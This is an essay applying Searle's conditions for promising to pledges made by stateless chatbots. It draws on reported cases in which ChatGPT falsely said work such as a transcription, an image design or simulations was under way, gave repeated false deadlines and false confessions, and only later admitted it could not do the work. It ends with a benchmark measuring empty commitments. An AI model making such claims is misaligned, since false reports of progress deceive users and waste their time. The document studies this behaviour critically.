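# Searle's conditions for promising, applied to the pledges of stateless chatbots

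## What Searle requires of a promise, and what a stateless chatbot lacks

A promise is a commitment to another person to do something, usually made in words. The American philosopher John Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, listed nine conditions under which a speaker makes a promise by uttering a sentence. He restated the list in *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969), the third chapter of his book *Speech Acts*. Searle had human speakers in mind, but chatbots now produce sentences that look like promises, such as "I'll follow up" at the end of an exchange or "next time I'll do better" after a mistake. Some chatbots do nothing until the user writes again and keep no record of earlier conversations. Whether their sentences are promises, and what is wrong with them if they are, depends on the details of Searle's conditions and on what the chatbot can do after producing them.

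### Speech acts and the rules behind them

A person who speaks makes noises and may bore her listener, but she also states something, or asks, orders, warns or apologises. Searle called this last group illocutionary acts, a term he took from J. L. Austin. They are now more often called speech acts, meaning what a speaker does in saying something. *How to Do Things with Words* (Austin, 1962) had drawn attention to sentences that look like statements but state nothing. Someone who says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" while smashing a bottle against the stem is naming the ship, not describing a naming, provided that she is the person appointed to do it.

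Searle and Vanderveken (1985), in *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, divided a simple speech act into a content and a force. "You will leave the room" and "Leave the room!" have the same content, that you will leave the room, but the first normally has the force of a prediction and the second that of an order. Promises have their own force, and Searle tries to define it in most of his nine conditions.

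Searle thought of speech acts as moves in a game. Some rules regulate behaviour that would go on without them, as table manners regulate eating. Others, which Searle called constitutive rules, create the behaviour, as the rules of football make it possible to score a touchdown. Constitutive rules often have the form "X counts as Y". Searle used them to explain how a promise can create an obligation. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume found it so mysterious that a person could make an obligation by willing one that he compared promising to transubstantiation, in a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008). For Searle, asking how a promise can create an obligation is like asking how a touchdown can create six points, and one can only answer by stating the rule. This tells us what a promise is, but not obviously why anyone ought to keep one.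 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as separate questions on which the same philosopher may take different lines. Searle's conditions bear on the first question.

### The nine conditions

Searle compared his task to writing down the rules of chess after learning the game by playing. He looked for conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for promising. He did not expect a perfect fit, because the ordinary notion of a promise has no strict rules and people make many odd and borderline promises. So he began with the central case, a sincere promise with no defects, and adjusted the list afterwards. Such conditions are now called felicity conditions, after Austin, who called a speech act that goes wrong "unhappy".

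Suppose Ann has borrowed a novel from Ben and tells him, "I promise to return your book on Friday." According to Searle, she has promised sincerely and without defect if and only if the following conditions hold.

1. Normal conditions for serious talk obtain. Ann and Ben both know English, both are conscious of what they are doing, nobody is threatening Ann, no deafness or laryngitis gets in the way, and the two of them are not acting in a play or telling jokes.
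2. Ann expresses a proposition, here that she will return the book on Friday. Searle lists this separately so that he can keep the content apart from the force.
3. In that proposition Ann predicates a future act of herself. She cannot promise to have returned the book last week, and she cannot promise that her brother will return it, though she can promise to see that he does. "Act" is broad here: it covers refraining from something, doing it repeatedly, or remaining in a certain state. Conditions 2 and 3 are the propositional content conditions.
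4. Ben would prefer Ann to return the book, and Ann believes that he would. This separates promises from threats, since a promise is a pledge to do something for a person and a threat is a pledge to do something to him.
5. It is not obvious to both of them that Ann will return the book anyway. If she is already holding it out to him, her promise has no point. Searle's own example is a happily married man who promises his wife that he will not desert her in the next week, and who will probably worry her by saying so. Conditions 4 and 5 are preparatory conditions.
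6. Ann intends to return the book. This is the sincerity condition. Searle adds no separate condition that she must think she can do it, because he takes the intention to entail that belief.
7. Ann intends that her words will place her under an obligation to return the book. This is the essential condition, and for Searle it is why Dickens's Mr Pickwick never promised to marry anyone.
8. Ann intends Ben to come to believe that conditions 6 and 7 hold. She intends him to get there by recognising that she wants him to believe it, and to recognise that because he knows what such a sentence conventionally does.
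9. The rules of English are such that a speaker utters this sentence correctly and sincerely if and only if conditions 1 to 8 hold.

Condition 8 is the hardest to follow, and Searle admitted that he was not fully confident of his defence of it. It comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that to mean something is to intend an effect on an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. Searle thought this left out convention. In his example, an American soldier captured by Italian troops wants them to take him for a German officer. He recites the only line of German he knows, from a poem about lemon trees, hoping they know too little German to understand it. He has the intentions Grice required, but his words do not mean "I am a German officer". Conditions 8 and 9 together exclude cases like this, where a speaker tries to convey something that his words are not conventionally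 used to say.

Conditions 1, 8 and 9 apply in some form to any ordinary speech act. The features peculiar to promising are in conditions 2 to 7.

### The insincere promise

Ann may say all this without intending to return the book. Condition 6 then fails, and on the list as it stands she has not promised. But "Insincere promises are promises nonetheless," Searle wrote, and he replaced condition 6 with a weaker one, 6*, which requires only that Ann intend her words to make her responsible for intending to return the book. His evidence is that nobody can say without absurdity "I promise to return it but I do not intend to". A speaker who promises claims to have the intention, and she is insincere if she lacks it.

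Searle's revised condition 6* still requires the speaker to have an intention, though a different one from before, and condition 7 is unchanged. The swindler in Searle's account intends to take on an obligation but does not intend to fulfil it. A speaker with no intentions of any kind fails both conditions and so has made no promise, not even an insincere one. People who say that a chatbot "promises insincerely" sometimes seem to mean only that it has no intentions behind its words, which on Searle's account is a different charge from insincerity.

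Austin had already drawn roughly the same distinction, between misfires and abuses. In a misfire, the act is not performed at all, as when the purser conducts the wedding instead of the captain. An abuse is an act that is performed but hollow. Austin classed the insincere "I promise" as an abuse, so the speaker has still promised, though in bad faith. He thought that denying this would give a man who refuses to pay a lost bet an easy defence.

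### The five rules and their order

Searle derived five rules from conditions 2 to 7 for using any expression that marks an utterance as a promise, such as "I promise."

| Rule | What it lays down for "I promise" | Source | How Ann could fall foul of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Propositional content | Use it only where the sentence or the surrounding talk predicates a future act of the speaker | Conditions 2 and 3 | "I promise that my brother will return your book" |
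| 2. Preparatory | Use it only if the hearer would prefer the act and the speaker believes so | Condition 4 | Ben hopes she will keep the book |
| 3. Preparatory | Use it only if it is not obvious to both that the speaker will do the act anyway | Condition 5 | She is already handing the book over |
| 4. Sincerity | Use it only if the speaker intends to do the act | Condition 6 | She has decided to sell the book |
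| 5. Essential | Using it counts as undertaking an obligation to do the act | Condition 7 | Nothing to break |

The last row looks odd because rule 5 is a different kind of rule. Rules 1 to 4 are close to instructions, and a speaker can disobey them. Rule 5 is constitutive, like the rule that a ball carried over the line counts for six points, so it can fail to apply but nobody can disobey it.

Searle also ordered the rules. Rules 2 to 5 apply only if the speaker satisfies rule 1, and rule 5 applies only if she also satisfies rules 2 and 3. Rule 5 does not depend on rule 4, which is right if a liar's promise still binds him.

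A sentence that looks like a promise can fail in three ways. It may be a defective promise, where Ann has promised but a preparatory condition does not hold, because Ben doesn't want the book back or because she was plainly about to return it anyway. It may be an insincere promise, where she takes responsibility for intending to return the book but has no such intention. Or it may not be a promise, because its content is not a future act of her own, because she never meant to put herself under an obligation, or because she was speaking a line in a play, in which case condition 1 fails. A speaker can also go wrong in more than one way at once, as in Austin's example of insincerely promising a donkey a carrot.

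### Where Searle's account pulls two ways

Searle's verdict of "defective promise" is hard to reconcile with the order of his rules. Suppose that Ben has bought a new copy and would be glad if Ann kept the old one. Ann doesn't know this and says that she promises to return it on Friday. In his comments on condition 4, Searle calls such a promise defective, which suggests that she has still made a promise. But rule 5 applies only if rule 2 is satisfied, and here it is not, so Ann's words do not count as undertaking an obligation. Since Searle says that undertaking an obligation is the essential feature of a promise, she has not promised anything.

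One of Searle's examples under condition 4 supports the same conclusion. A teacher "promises" to fail an idle student whose essay comes in late. Searle is inclined to call this a warning or a threat rather than a promise, with "I promise" added for emphasis. The student doesn't want the grade, so condition 4 fails. Searle's general statement treats such a promise as defective, but in this example he is inclined to say there is no promise at all. Perhaps the difference is that the teacher knows what the student wants, whereas Ann is honestly mistaken about Ben. That would make the speaker's belief matter more than the hearer's actual preference, though Searle requires both and does not rank them.

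Searle is equally loose about what the conditions are for. In the 1965 paper he introduces each of them as necessary for promising, but a page later he offers them as an analysis of promising "sincerely (and non-defectively)", which is narrower. By *The structure of illocutionary acts* he had settled on the narrower analysis. He adds there that a condition can be part of the very notion of an act and still fail in a given case without preventing the speaker from performing the act. This allows for defective promises, but he kept the ordering of the five rules in the book, so the conflict remained.

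The 1969 remark seems closer to how people judge. If Ann forgets about Friday, most of us would say that she broke a promise that happened not to matter to Ben. The husband who swears not to leave his wife this week has said something tactless, but it would be strange to tell him that his promise doesn't bind him. Someone who follows the order of the rules has to accept the odd result that neither of them made a promise, but can reply that Searle meant the rules as the exact statement and the talk of "defects" as a gloss. So when an utterance's only fault lies in a preparatory condition, it is a defective promise according to Searle's remarks about defects, but no promise at all according to the order of his rules.

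### What "stateless" means

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. Given some text, the model computes how likely each possible next fragment is. The surrounding program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. It normally contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results the program has added.

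Conversations with a chatbot easily give users the wrong impression that it remembers them. When a user sends a second message, the program typically sends the model the whole exchange again, with the new message at the end. The model has kept nothing from its earlier computation that this text doesn't supply. (Some systems store intermediate results, but only to avoid processing the same text again.) A chatbot can therefore refer back correctly to something from ten minutes ago with no memory beyond the text it has just received.

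The computation stops once the reply is complete, so nothing keeps track of time or continues working on the user's problem. If the user writes again later in the same conversation, the program gives the model the old text and the model produces another reply. If the user opens a new conversation, the model starts with the same weights but without the old exchange in its context window. A company may train a later model on logged conversations, but this produces new weights, and there is no particular reason to expect them to preserve a given pledge to a given user.

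A stateless chatbot runs only when a user writes and carries nothing from one conversation to the next. These are properties of a deployment, meaning a model together with the tools, memory and schedule that a product gives it, and not of language models as such. If the same model can write notes to a file, and the program places those notes in the context window of the next conversation, information carries over. If a scheduler starts the model at nine on Friday morning with a note listing what is due, the model runs without waiting for the user. The weights can be identical in all these products, and so can the sentence "I'll follow up", so one can't tell from the sentence or the model's name whether anything is in place to act on it.

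Ann continues to exist between Tuesday, when she makes her promise, and Friday, when it falls due. She can put the book by the door, she will probably remember the promise, and Ben can telephone her if she doesn't. Searle's nine conditions include nothing like this, presumably because human speakers normally have it, and Searle said that he was analysing the centre of the concept and ignoring the fringe.

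### Can a language model be the speaker?

One might object that condition 1 already settles the question, since it requires that speaker and hearer be conscious of what they are doing. Near the start of the 1965 paper, Searle makes a stronger claim: to take a mark as a message at all, one must regard it as produced by a being with certain intentions. If scholars became certain that water erosion had made the Mayan hieroglyphs, they could no longer try to decipher them. Someone who puts a language model's output in the same class as marks left by erosion will hold that no chatbot has ever promised, stated or asked anything. On that view, having memory or a scheduler makes no difference to whether a chatbot can promise.

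Comparing a chatbot's replies to the products of erosion is awkward, because people read the replies as messages and get answers to their questions from them. The model also learned from a vast amount of text that people wrote with intentions, and a company set it up to address customers. None of this proves that the model has intentions of its own, but it does mean that the speaker could be something other than the computation alone, such as the product or the company behind it. One can also grant, for the sake of argument, that something in the machine plays the role of an intention, and then ask whether Searle's remaining conditions hold. The answer varies between deployments, even if one's view of machine minds stays the same.

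Statelessness affects only some of Searle's conditions. The user who asks for a follow-up plainly wants one (condition 4), and she does not already know that it will come (condition 5). Condition 3 is harder to satisfy because it is unclear what "I" refers to. If it refers to the run of computation that produced the sentence, that run ends with the reply and cannot perform any future act. If it refers to the product, future acts are possible, but a stateless product can perform them only when the user comes back. The question does not arise for Ann, because the woman who speaks on Tuesday is the same person who owes a book on Friday. Conditions 6 and 7 also raise the question of what a chatbot could intend, since it may have no information about its own deployment.

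### A promise, a prediction and a stated intention

The two sentences at issue are "I'll follow up" and "next time I'll do better". This report calls them pledges, because calling them promises would assume an answer to whether they are promises. Searle confined his analysis to "full-blown explicit promises" and set aside those that people make by hints or elliptical turns of phrase. Neither pledge contains the words "I promise", so his nine conditions, read strictly, do not cover them.

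Searle also held that context often makes the force of an utterance clear without words like "I promise", so a bare "I will" can be enough. Roman law formally recognized such promises. The jurist Gaius, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists "Will you convey?" and the answer "I will convey" among the exchanges that create a verbal obligation. It is therefore fair to apply Searle's conditions to an implicit promise, as long as one first asks whether the speaker was promising or doing something else with the same words.

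The speaker might have been doing at least two things other than promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* makes the general point that an utterance's content alone doesn't settle its force. Its example is "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a forecast or an order. *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, a later paper of Searle's, opens by asking how we can tell that of three utterances one is a report, one a prediction and one a promise.

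Suppose Ann says only, "You'll have your book on Friday; I'll bring it round." She may be predicting, since she knows that she visits Ben's street every Friday. A prediction is an assertion about the future, so Ann should believe it and have some basis for it. If she doesn't bring the book on Friday, she was wrong, as a weather forecaster can be wrong. Or she may be telling Ben what she currently intends. Then what she says is honest if she has that intention on Tuesday. If she changes her mind on Wednesday, it would be considerate to tell Ben, but she has not broken a promise.

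*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2016) quotes a line from Austin's paper "Other Minds" saying that a person who has received a promise is "entitled to rely on it" and can make promises of his own on the strength of it. If Ann is promising, then Ben can promise the novel to his sister for Saturday. If Ann changes her mind on Wednesday, she is not free simply to act on the change, because she owes the obligation to Ben and only he can release her from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this as a temporary authority that the person promised holds over what the other does. Ben gains no such authority if Ann is only making a forecast or reporting her plans. In Searle's terms, the difference lies in condition 7, because Ann intends her words to place her under an obligation only if she is promising.

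A chatbot's pledge can be read as a prediction, a report of an intention or a promise, and each reading goes wrong in a different way. Suppose a user asks a stateless chatbot whether a refund has arrived, and the reply ends "I'll follow up tomorrow". As a prediction, this is false, because nothing will run tomorrow unless the user writes. As a report of an intention, it is true only if the chatbot had that intention, which brings back the dispute about machine minds. Only the third reading requires a choice between calling it a defective promise, an insincere one or no promise at all.

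Which reading is right depends mostly on context. If the user has asked, "Can you let me know tomorrow?", the answer "I'll follow up" plays the same role as the Roman "I will convey", and she would be right to hear a commitment in it. "Next time I'll do better" is harder to interpret. People say it after an apology, often as a resolution addressed as much to themselves as to others, and "better" names no definite act that the hearer could later demand. Searle's condition 3 allows a promise to do something repeatedly or to remain in a certain state, so this vagueness doesn't rule out a promise. But a user would have to say what the chatbot had committed itself to, and which later conversation was the "next time", before she could hold it to that sentence.

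## ChatGPT says it will come back with the finished work

Of the two pledges, "I'll follow up" is the easier one to hold a chatbot to, because the user can wait for the result. The AI editor of the technology site TechRadar did wait, as he described in its 2026 article *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this*. He had nine photographs of printed tables listing the first registered Brazilian jiu-jitsu black belts in the UK, about 250 entries in all, and he wanted them in a spreadsheet. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, assured him that the job was possible and recommended that it do the transcription itself, in stages. He agreed. ChatGPT replied that it would transcribe and structure the table by hand, and that its next message would contain a link to the spreadsheet.

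An hour later nothing had come, so he asked how much longer it would take. ChatGPT said two to three hours. The next day there was still no spreadsheet. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that it could not keep working in the background after a reply ended. After more failed attempts, it added that it could not do hours of transcription across several messages at all, and that "Stage 1 is in progress" had wrongly implied that it could. He finally got his data by having ChatGPT transcribe one page at a time and loading the files into Google Sheets himself.

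"Stage 1 is in progress" was a false assertion about the present, while the pledge is the sentence about the link, which is about the future. Taken literally, that pledge did not depend on work in the background, because ChatGPT would produce a next message as soon as the editor wrote again. When he did, the message contained an estimate but no link. If this was a promise, ChatGPT broke it with that message, a day before it conceded anything.

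Users of OpenAI's public forum describe similar exchanges. They posted because something had gone wrong, and they copied the transcripts themselves, so the posts illustrate such exchanges but don't show how common they are. In *Human behavior of misguide or cheating in ChatGPT?*, a user who was buying a food kiosk asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to alter a picture of it, with different signage and colours, a realistic rotisserie and a Taj Mahal backdrop. ChatGPT replied that it would work on the design and let the user know when it was ready. Ten minutes later it said it had not started. It then promised an update in about an hour, and later one in one to two hours. Almost a day into the exchange it was still offering a draft in "exactly 2 hours", which it called its "final and firm commitment". Later it said that the design was finished and that it was uploading the file. After several more messages,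 it finally said that it could not create or upload image files.

The user who started the thread *Simulations and GPT lies about its capabilities and wastes weeks with promises* waited longer. ChatGPT had offered to run simulations comparing the user's version of a fluid dynamics equation with the original, and estimated 10 to 20 days. It gave preliminary conclusions, then spent more than a week supposedly double-checking the results. After nearly a month, it replied that it could not do the work.

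None of this looks like a failure of memory. Each exchange apparently stayed within one conversation, so the program could send the model its earlier pledges along with every new message, and ChatGPT readily referred back to its missed deadlines. In the kiosk transcript, the product displayed the notice "Memory updated" several times. Of the two things a stateless chatbot lacks, memory and activity between messages, this deployment therefore lacked only the second. Another user in the simulations thread, who was waiting for a radio play, periodically sent a single letter or a comma to give ChatGPT a turn in which to report. ChatGPT did report, but by the user's account the reports were still false.

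### The transcription pledge and the nine conditions

ChatGPT's reply meets some of Searle's conditions fairly easily. It expressed the definite proposition that ChatGPT would turn the photographs into a spreadsheet (condition 2). The editor wanted this done and had just chosen the option (condition 4). ChatGPT had recommended it to him by saying that no names or dates would be lost, which at least reads as if it understood what he wanted. English speakers also regularly use sentences of this kind to commit themselves when someone has asked for something (condition 9), even without the words "I promise".

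Condition 5 also holds, though in an odd way, because it can hardly be obvious to both sides that the chatbot will do something anyway when it is certain not to do it.

Condition 1 is in dispute because it requires a speaker who is conscious of what he is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep, and so promises nothing. For anyone who thinks a model's output is a kind of sleep-talking, ChatGPT's pledge is not a promise either. Condition 1 also excludes play-acting, and one poster in the simulations thread comes close to invoking it. ChatGPT does no background work on its own, the poster writes, so a user who expects some is "roleplaying manager with it". If both sides had been pretending, there would be no promise, but the editor was waiting for a file and did not know that the exchange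 might be pretence.

Grammatically, the pledge meets condition 3 (a future act of the speaker), but it is still unclear what "I" refers to. The product is a more plausible referent here than it was for a pledge about a later conversation, because the same conversation was still open the next day and the editor could complain in it.

The remaining conditions, 6 to 8, concern the speaker's intentions. The kiosk transcript has the stronger evidence for condition 7, the intention to take on an obligation. Besides the "firm commitment", ChatGPT wrote that it owed the user results and apologised for missing the promised time. A person who wrote that could hardly claim afterwards to have been making a forecast, and any reader would take the words as a commitment. Whether anything in the system intended them that way is a separate question. Condition 8, which concerns getting the hearer to recognise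 those intentions, also depends on the answer.

So no condition on Searle's 1965 list clearly fails. Several are disputed, but mostly because of doubts about machine minds, which would be just as strong if the spreadsheet had arrived on time. The plain fault in the pledge was that nothing could do the work between messages, and Searle has no condition for that.

### Where ability belongs

Searle deliberately left out a condition on ability because he thought that intending to do something already includes believing one can do it. So the speaker must believe he can do what he promises, but none of the nine conditions depends on whether he actually can.

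Suppose Ann promises on Tuesday to return Ben's book on Friday, not knowing that her brother gave it to a charity shop on Monday. She intends to return it and thinks she can. Under Searle's 1965 conditions, her promise is sincere and without defect, even though she will fail to keep it.

Searle later treated ability as a preparatory condition. "Indirect Speech Acts" (1975) sets out to explain how a question such as "Can you pass the salt?" comes to be a request. According to a text on the subject from the University of Mosul (2025), the preparatory condition he relied on for requests is that the hearer is able to perform the act. In a promise the speaker is the one who is to act, so the matching condition would be that the speaker is able to perform it.

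Searle and Vanderveken wrote in 1985 that a person who promises presupposes that he can do the act and that it is in the hearer's interest. They treat these presuppositions as preparatory conditions. They say a speech act can be unsuccessful (as when one of them tries to excommunicate the other), successful but defective, or successful and free of defects. A promise to do something the hearer does not want fails a preparatory condition, but it can still be a successful, though defective, promise. This removes an awkward result of Searle's 1965 ordering of the rules, which seemed to imply that no promise is made when a preparatory condition fails.

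The older arrangement is still taught. West Texas A&M University's *Speech Act Theory* warns students not to count ability as a preparatory condition, since "Ability is part of sincerity."

On the 1985 version, Ann's promise is sincere but defective, because the book was already gone. If she gave it away herself and remembers doing so, she cannot intend to return it, and her promise is insincere on both versions. (A person with a failing memory raises the harder question of whether one can intend to do what one merely expects not to do.) If Ann instead hasn't seen the book for months and promises to return it without thinking about where it might be, she isn't lying. But she has no belief that she can return it, so by Searle's reasoning she doesn't intend to either, and condition 6 fails for her too.

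The table applies this to a speaker who cannot do the promised act but takes responsibility for intending to do it, assuming that every condition unrelated to ability or intention holds.

| What the speaker thinks | Searle, 1965 | Searle and Vanderveken, 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| That it can do the act | Sincere, no defect | Sincere, but defective |
| That it cannot | Insincere | Insincere, and defective for lack of ability |
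| Nothing either way | Insincere, strictly speaking | Insincere, strictly speaking, and defective for lack of ability |

Every entry in the last column includes a defect, so if ChatGPT made a promise, the transcription pledge is defective in the 1985 sense, whatever ChatGPT thought. Under the 1965 version, we can't reach a verdict on the pledge until we determine what ChatGPT thought.

### Mendoza's objection

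In *Reply to John Searle's Conjunctive Conditions for Non-defective Promising* (2013), Mendoza argues that a promise can meet all of Searle's 1965 conditions even if the promised act cannot be fulfilled. The problem is the sincerity condition, which requires only that the speaker believe the act is possible. It does not explain what "possible" covers and leaves that judgment to the speaker.

Mendoza's example is the wedding vow "I promise to love you all the days of my life". A groom may sincerely promise lifelong affection, the dictionary meaning of "love", while the Catholic Church takes the same words to include fidelity and staying married. He then meets all of Searle's conditions without knowing what he has promised. Mendoza's remedy is an extra "Discharge Condition", which counts an act as fulfillable if the speaker has stated in the sentence every meaning it carries in the context.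 The groom would have to mention fidelity and staying married in his vow.

The complaint fits the chatbot cases better than the remedy does. ChatGPT's pledge to the editor was very explicit, specifying the photographs, the table, and a link in the next message. In the kiosk exchange, the pledges became more explicit during the day, from "soon" to two hours for a draft and six for the final version, but the user came no closer to getting a picture. Mendoza's problem with the vow was that it was vague, whereas the chatbots lacked the means to do what they pledged, which more precise wording can't supply.

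In a footnote, Mendoza relies on a stronger premise, that one cannot promise what one cannot do. On that premise, neither the editor nor the kiosk buyer received a promise. The premise seems too strong. Suppose Ann promises Ben a lift to the airport, not knowing that someone stole her car an hour ago. Because she promised, she owes him a phone call and perhaps a taxi when she finds out. The 1985 version is consistent with this, since it treats her promise as defective but still a promise.

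Searle could reply that he was analysing how people make promises, not whether they can keep them. That is a fair answer when something goes wrong later, such as Ann falling ill on Thursday. It is less convincing when the act was already impossible at the time of the promise, because then the promise was faulty from the start. Mendoza is right that the 1965 list doesn't cover this fault.

### What ChatGPT can be said to have believed

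ChatGPT's final account of its limits was correct, which makes its earlier pledges harder to judge. In the meantime the editor had only complained, and nobody had taught it anything about how it worked, so whatever enabled it to state the limit on the second day was presumably there on the first.

On one reading, ChatGPT knew it could not do the work and was insincere when it gave the editor an estimate of two to three hours. Several forum users see it this way, and the one who asked for the simulations calls it wilful lying. That user also reports stronger evidence for this reading than ChatGPT's late admission that it could not run simulations. When the user continued in the same thread after the admission, ChatGPT offered another analysis that would take ten days. Unless the program had cut the admission for length, the model generated this new offer from text that included it.

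A speaker can have information that rules out keeping a promise and still make the promise sincerely. Ann may agree to meet Ben on Friday, forgetting that she will be in Rome. If he asked where she would be that day, she would say "Rome" at once, so in one sense she knows she can't come. But her promise is sincere, because when she makes it she thinks she can. ChatGPT's first pledge in each conversation could be like that. The later ones are harder to excuse. If Ann said "Rome" and a minute later again promised to meet Ben on Friday, he would doubt either her good faith or that she was following what she herself had said.

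The second doubt leads to the other reading, on which ChatGPT had no settled belief about its abilities, so its pledges could not contradict one. The model continues the text it receives. In the text it learned from, people asked to do a big job often reply with a plan and a date, and people facing an angry customer often confess. On this reading, the confession is no better evidence of what ChatGPT believed than the plan was.

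The transcripts give this some support, because ChatGPT's confessions were often wrong too. It told the editor that his question about timing had "paused the build", but there was no build. It told the kiosk buyer that it had miscalculated the time needed and that nothing was wrong with the tools. When the buyer wrote that the design must surely be done by now, it agreed that it was. Challenging it did not reliably produce the truth either. Once, when the buyer demanded that it deliver or admit that it was incapable, it offered an update in two hours.

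A model may also lack the information it would need to form a belief about whether it can do the work later. That depends on which tools the product gives it, and OpenAI changes these while the model's weights stay fixed. One poster in the simulations thread guesses that the habit came from training with tools, where telling a user to wait makes sense because a program is running. The editor guesses instead that ChatGPT is built to be helpful and avoids saying no, but that would explain the pledge on either reading.

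Reminding ChatGPT in advance that it can't come back later might help show whether it already believes this and is hiding it, or has no view on the matter. The reminder should change little if ChatGPT already held the belief, but would supply the belief if it had none. Andrew, a coder, started the thread *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does* after promised work failed to arrive. Another user replied that reminding ChatGPT that it can't "get back to me" helps to stop this. That is one person's impression, and a reminder might also restrain a model that was lying, because it would now know that the user is aware of its limits.

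The second reading seems to fit the record better, because it explains the false confessions as well as the false pledges. It puts ChatGPT in the last row of the table, for speakers with no view either way, while the first reading puts it in the row above. Both rows give "insincere", but in different senses. On the first reading ChatGPT resembles Searle's swindler, and on the second it resembles the Ann who never thought about where the book was. A speaker with no settled belief may also not take responsibility for an intention at all. In that case even the weaker condition 6* fails, and ChatGPT made no promise for the editor to complain about.

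### What OpenAI's scheduled tasks allow

The limit that ChatGPT described to the editor was never true of every use of the product. OpenAI's *Tasks* (2025) describes a feature that lets ChatGPT carry out an instruction later, once or on a schedule, and deliver the result by push notification or email. The editor also knew of Agent mode, in which ChatGPT works through a task in steps while the user does something else, but he thought agents were unreliable at reading dense scanned tables. Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* reported that in June 2026 OpenAI gave Tasks its own page, called Scheduled, where users can pause, edit and delete their tasks.

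OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, as it stood in October 2026, gives the current rules. Free users can have three active tasks and can run one at most once a day, within a loose window such as "morning". Paying users can have up to 15, depending on the plan, and eligible plans allow hourly runs and exact times. On most paid plans, an incoming email, a Slack message or activity on the code-hosting site GitHub can also start a task. OpenAI's example of a request is "Let me know when my package is delivered." ChatGPT responds by creating a monitoring task and displaying a confirmation. It had told the kiosk buyer much the same thing, that it would let the user know, but for the parcel a task will now run and check.

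Scheduling gives ChatGPT a way to run later, which is one part of ability, but it does not make ChatGPT able to do the work. A task created inside a project (a folder of related chats and files) cannot read the files stored there, so it could not have read the editor's nine photographs. Scheduling would not have helped the kiosk buyer either if, as ChatGPT finally told them, it could not edit or upload the image.

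OpenAI does not explain on the help page how users should interpret a reply that claims work is under way when no task exists. It has measured how consistently its models follow the Model Spec, its general standard for their conduct. The rate was 72% for GPT-4o, the model in the kiosk transcript, and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those rates cover the whole Model Spec, so they do not show how often either model falsely claims to be doing work.

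Users can check the Scheduled page to see whether ChatGPT has set up a task. If ChatGPT writes "I'll let you know" and the page lists no task, they have little reason to wait for a notification. If the page does list one, the 1985 condition on ability probably holds when ChatGPT makes the pledge, though the task can still pause later, for instance if the user archives its chat.

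## The same reminder promised in five deployments

The forum users and the TechRadar editor could only guess what ChatGPT was able to do when it promised them results. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built five versions of a chatbot, each with a known set of tools. They sent the same requests to the same models in all five versions and checked every reply against what the version that gave it could do.

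They call a promise an empty commitment if it is for an action after the current turn and nothing in the chatbot's tools or runtime can carry it out. A turn runs from the user's message to the end of the reply and includes any calls the chatbot makes to its tools. Nobody has to wait until tomorrow to find an empty commitment, because the reply and the list of tools are enough. Promises that depend only on the user's next message don't count. "Once you send the file, I'll review it" is safe, since the chatbot will run again when the file arrives. (Read literally, the pledge to the TechRadar editor, a link in the next message, would fall outside the count too.)

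Tang and colleagues describe three ways a chatbot's commitment may be empty. In a capability failure, the chatbot lacks a tool, as when one without email promises to email a summary. In a temporal failure, it won't be running at the time, as with "I'll remind you tomorrow". In an agentive failure, the commitment depends on someone else, as when a chatbot that can't pass anything to a colleague says "A colleague will call you back". For Searle, the agentive failure is a different sort of fault because it breaks his rule on propositional content, predicating an act of the colleague rather than the speaker. The statement is a promise only if it means that the speaker will see to the call.

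### What the models did

The benchmark has 293 requests, of which 93 ask for a reminder. The other 200 are split equally among requests to watch for an event, have a person call back, deliver something later, and remember something for the next conversation. Tang and colleagues tested four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) of 8 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol separately. The tools were dummies that returned fixed results, so no reminder reached anyone.

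Each reply received one label. Three labels are failures: the reply claims to have done something it has not done ("Done! Reminder set"), makes an empty commitment, or makes a promise without calling a tool that could have secured it. Tang and colleagues call that last kind of promise unanchored, and a promise backed by the tool call anchored. Replies that honestly say no, perhaps suggesting that the user set a phone alarm, are deferrals and count as good outcomes. A reply that declines to do something the chatbot could have done is an over-refusal.

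The table gives the combined failure rates for the four open-weight models. In these runs they acted as a general assistant, and nobody had told them when they would run or what they would remember.

| Deployment | What the chatbot has | Replies that fail |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Only the conversation | 45.9% |
| Basic tools | Clock, calculator, document search | 32.8% |
| Scheduler | Basic tools, plus scheduled tasks and reminders | 14.8% |
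| Memory | Basic tools, plus notes that later conversations can read | 28.8% |
| Tickets | Basic tools, plus tickets and escalation to a human team | 23.7% |

With no tools, the models failed in 45.9% of replies, making empty commitments in 37.2% and false claims in 8.7%. Another 41.2% of replies were honest deferrals, so these models can decline and often do. Qwen had the lowest failure rate, at 35.5%, and Ministral the highest, at 59.7%.

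It is surprising that a calculator and a clock help at all. Tang and colleagues say that these tools "barely help", but the rate drops by 13 points, and the effect varies by model. Llama's rate fell from 50.2% to 19.5%, while Gemma's rose from 38.2% to 47.4%. Perhaps some models can infer from a short list of tools which ones they lack, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

Replies failed most often when users asked the model to remember something. With no tools, 82.0% of these replies failed across the general assistant and a version playing a utility company's support agent, compared with 18.8% of replies to requests to watch for an event. Models usually answer "remind me" or "tell me when" by saying they can't and giving instructions for doing it on a phone, but they readily say "I'll remember that." The support agent failed less often overall than the general assistant (30.6%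 with no tools), but more than a quarter of its promises were about what a colleague would do, compared with 1.3% of the general assistant's.

With no tools, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of its replies and deferred in 81.6%. It made no false claims in any of its 5,860 replies.

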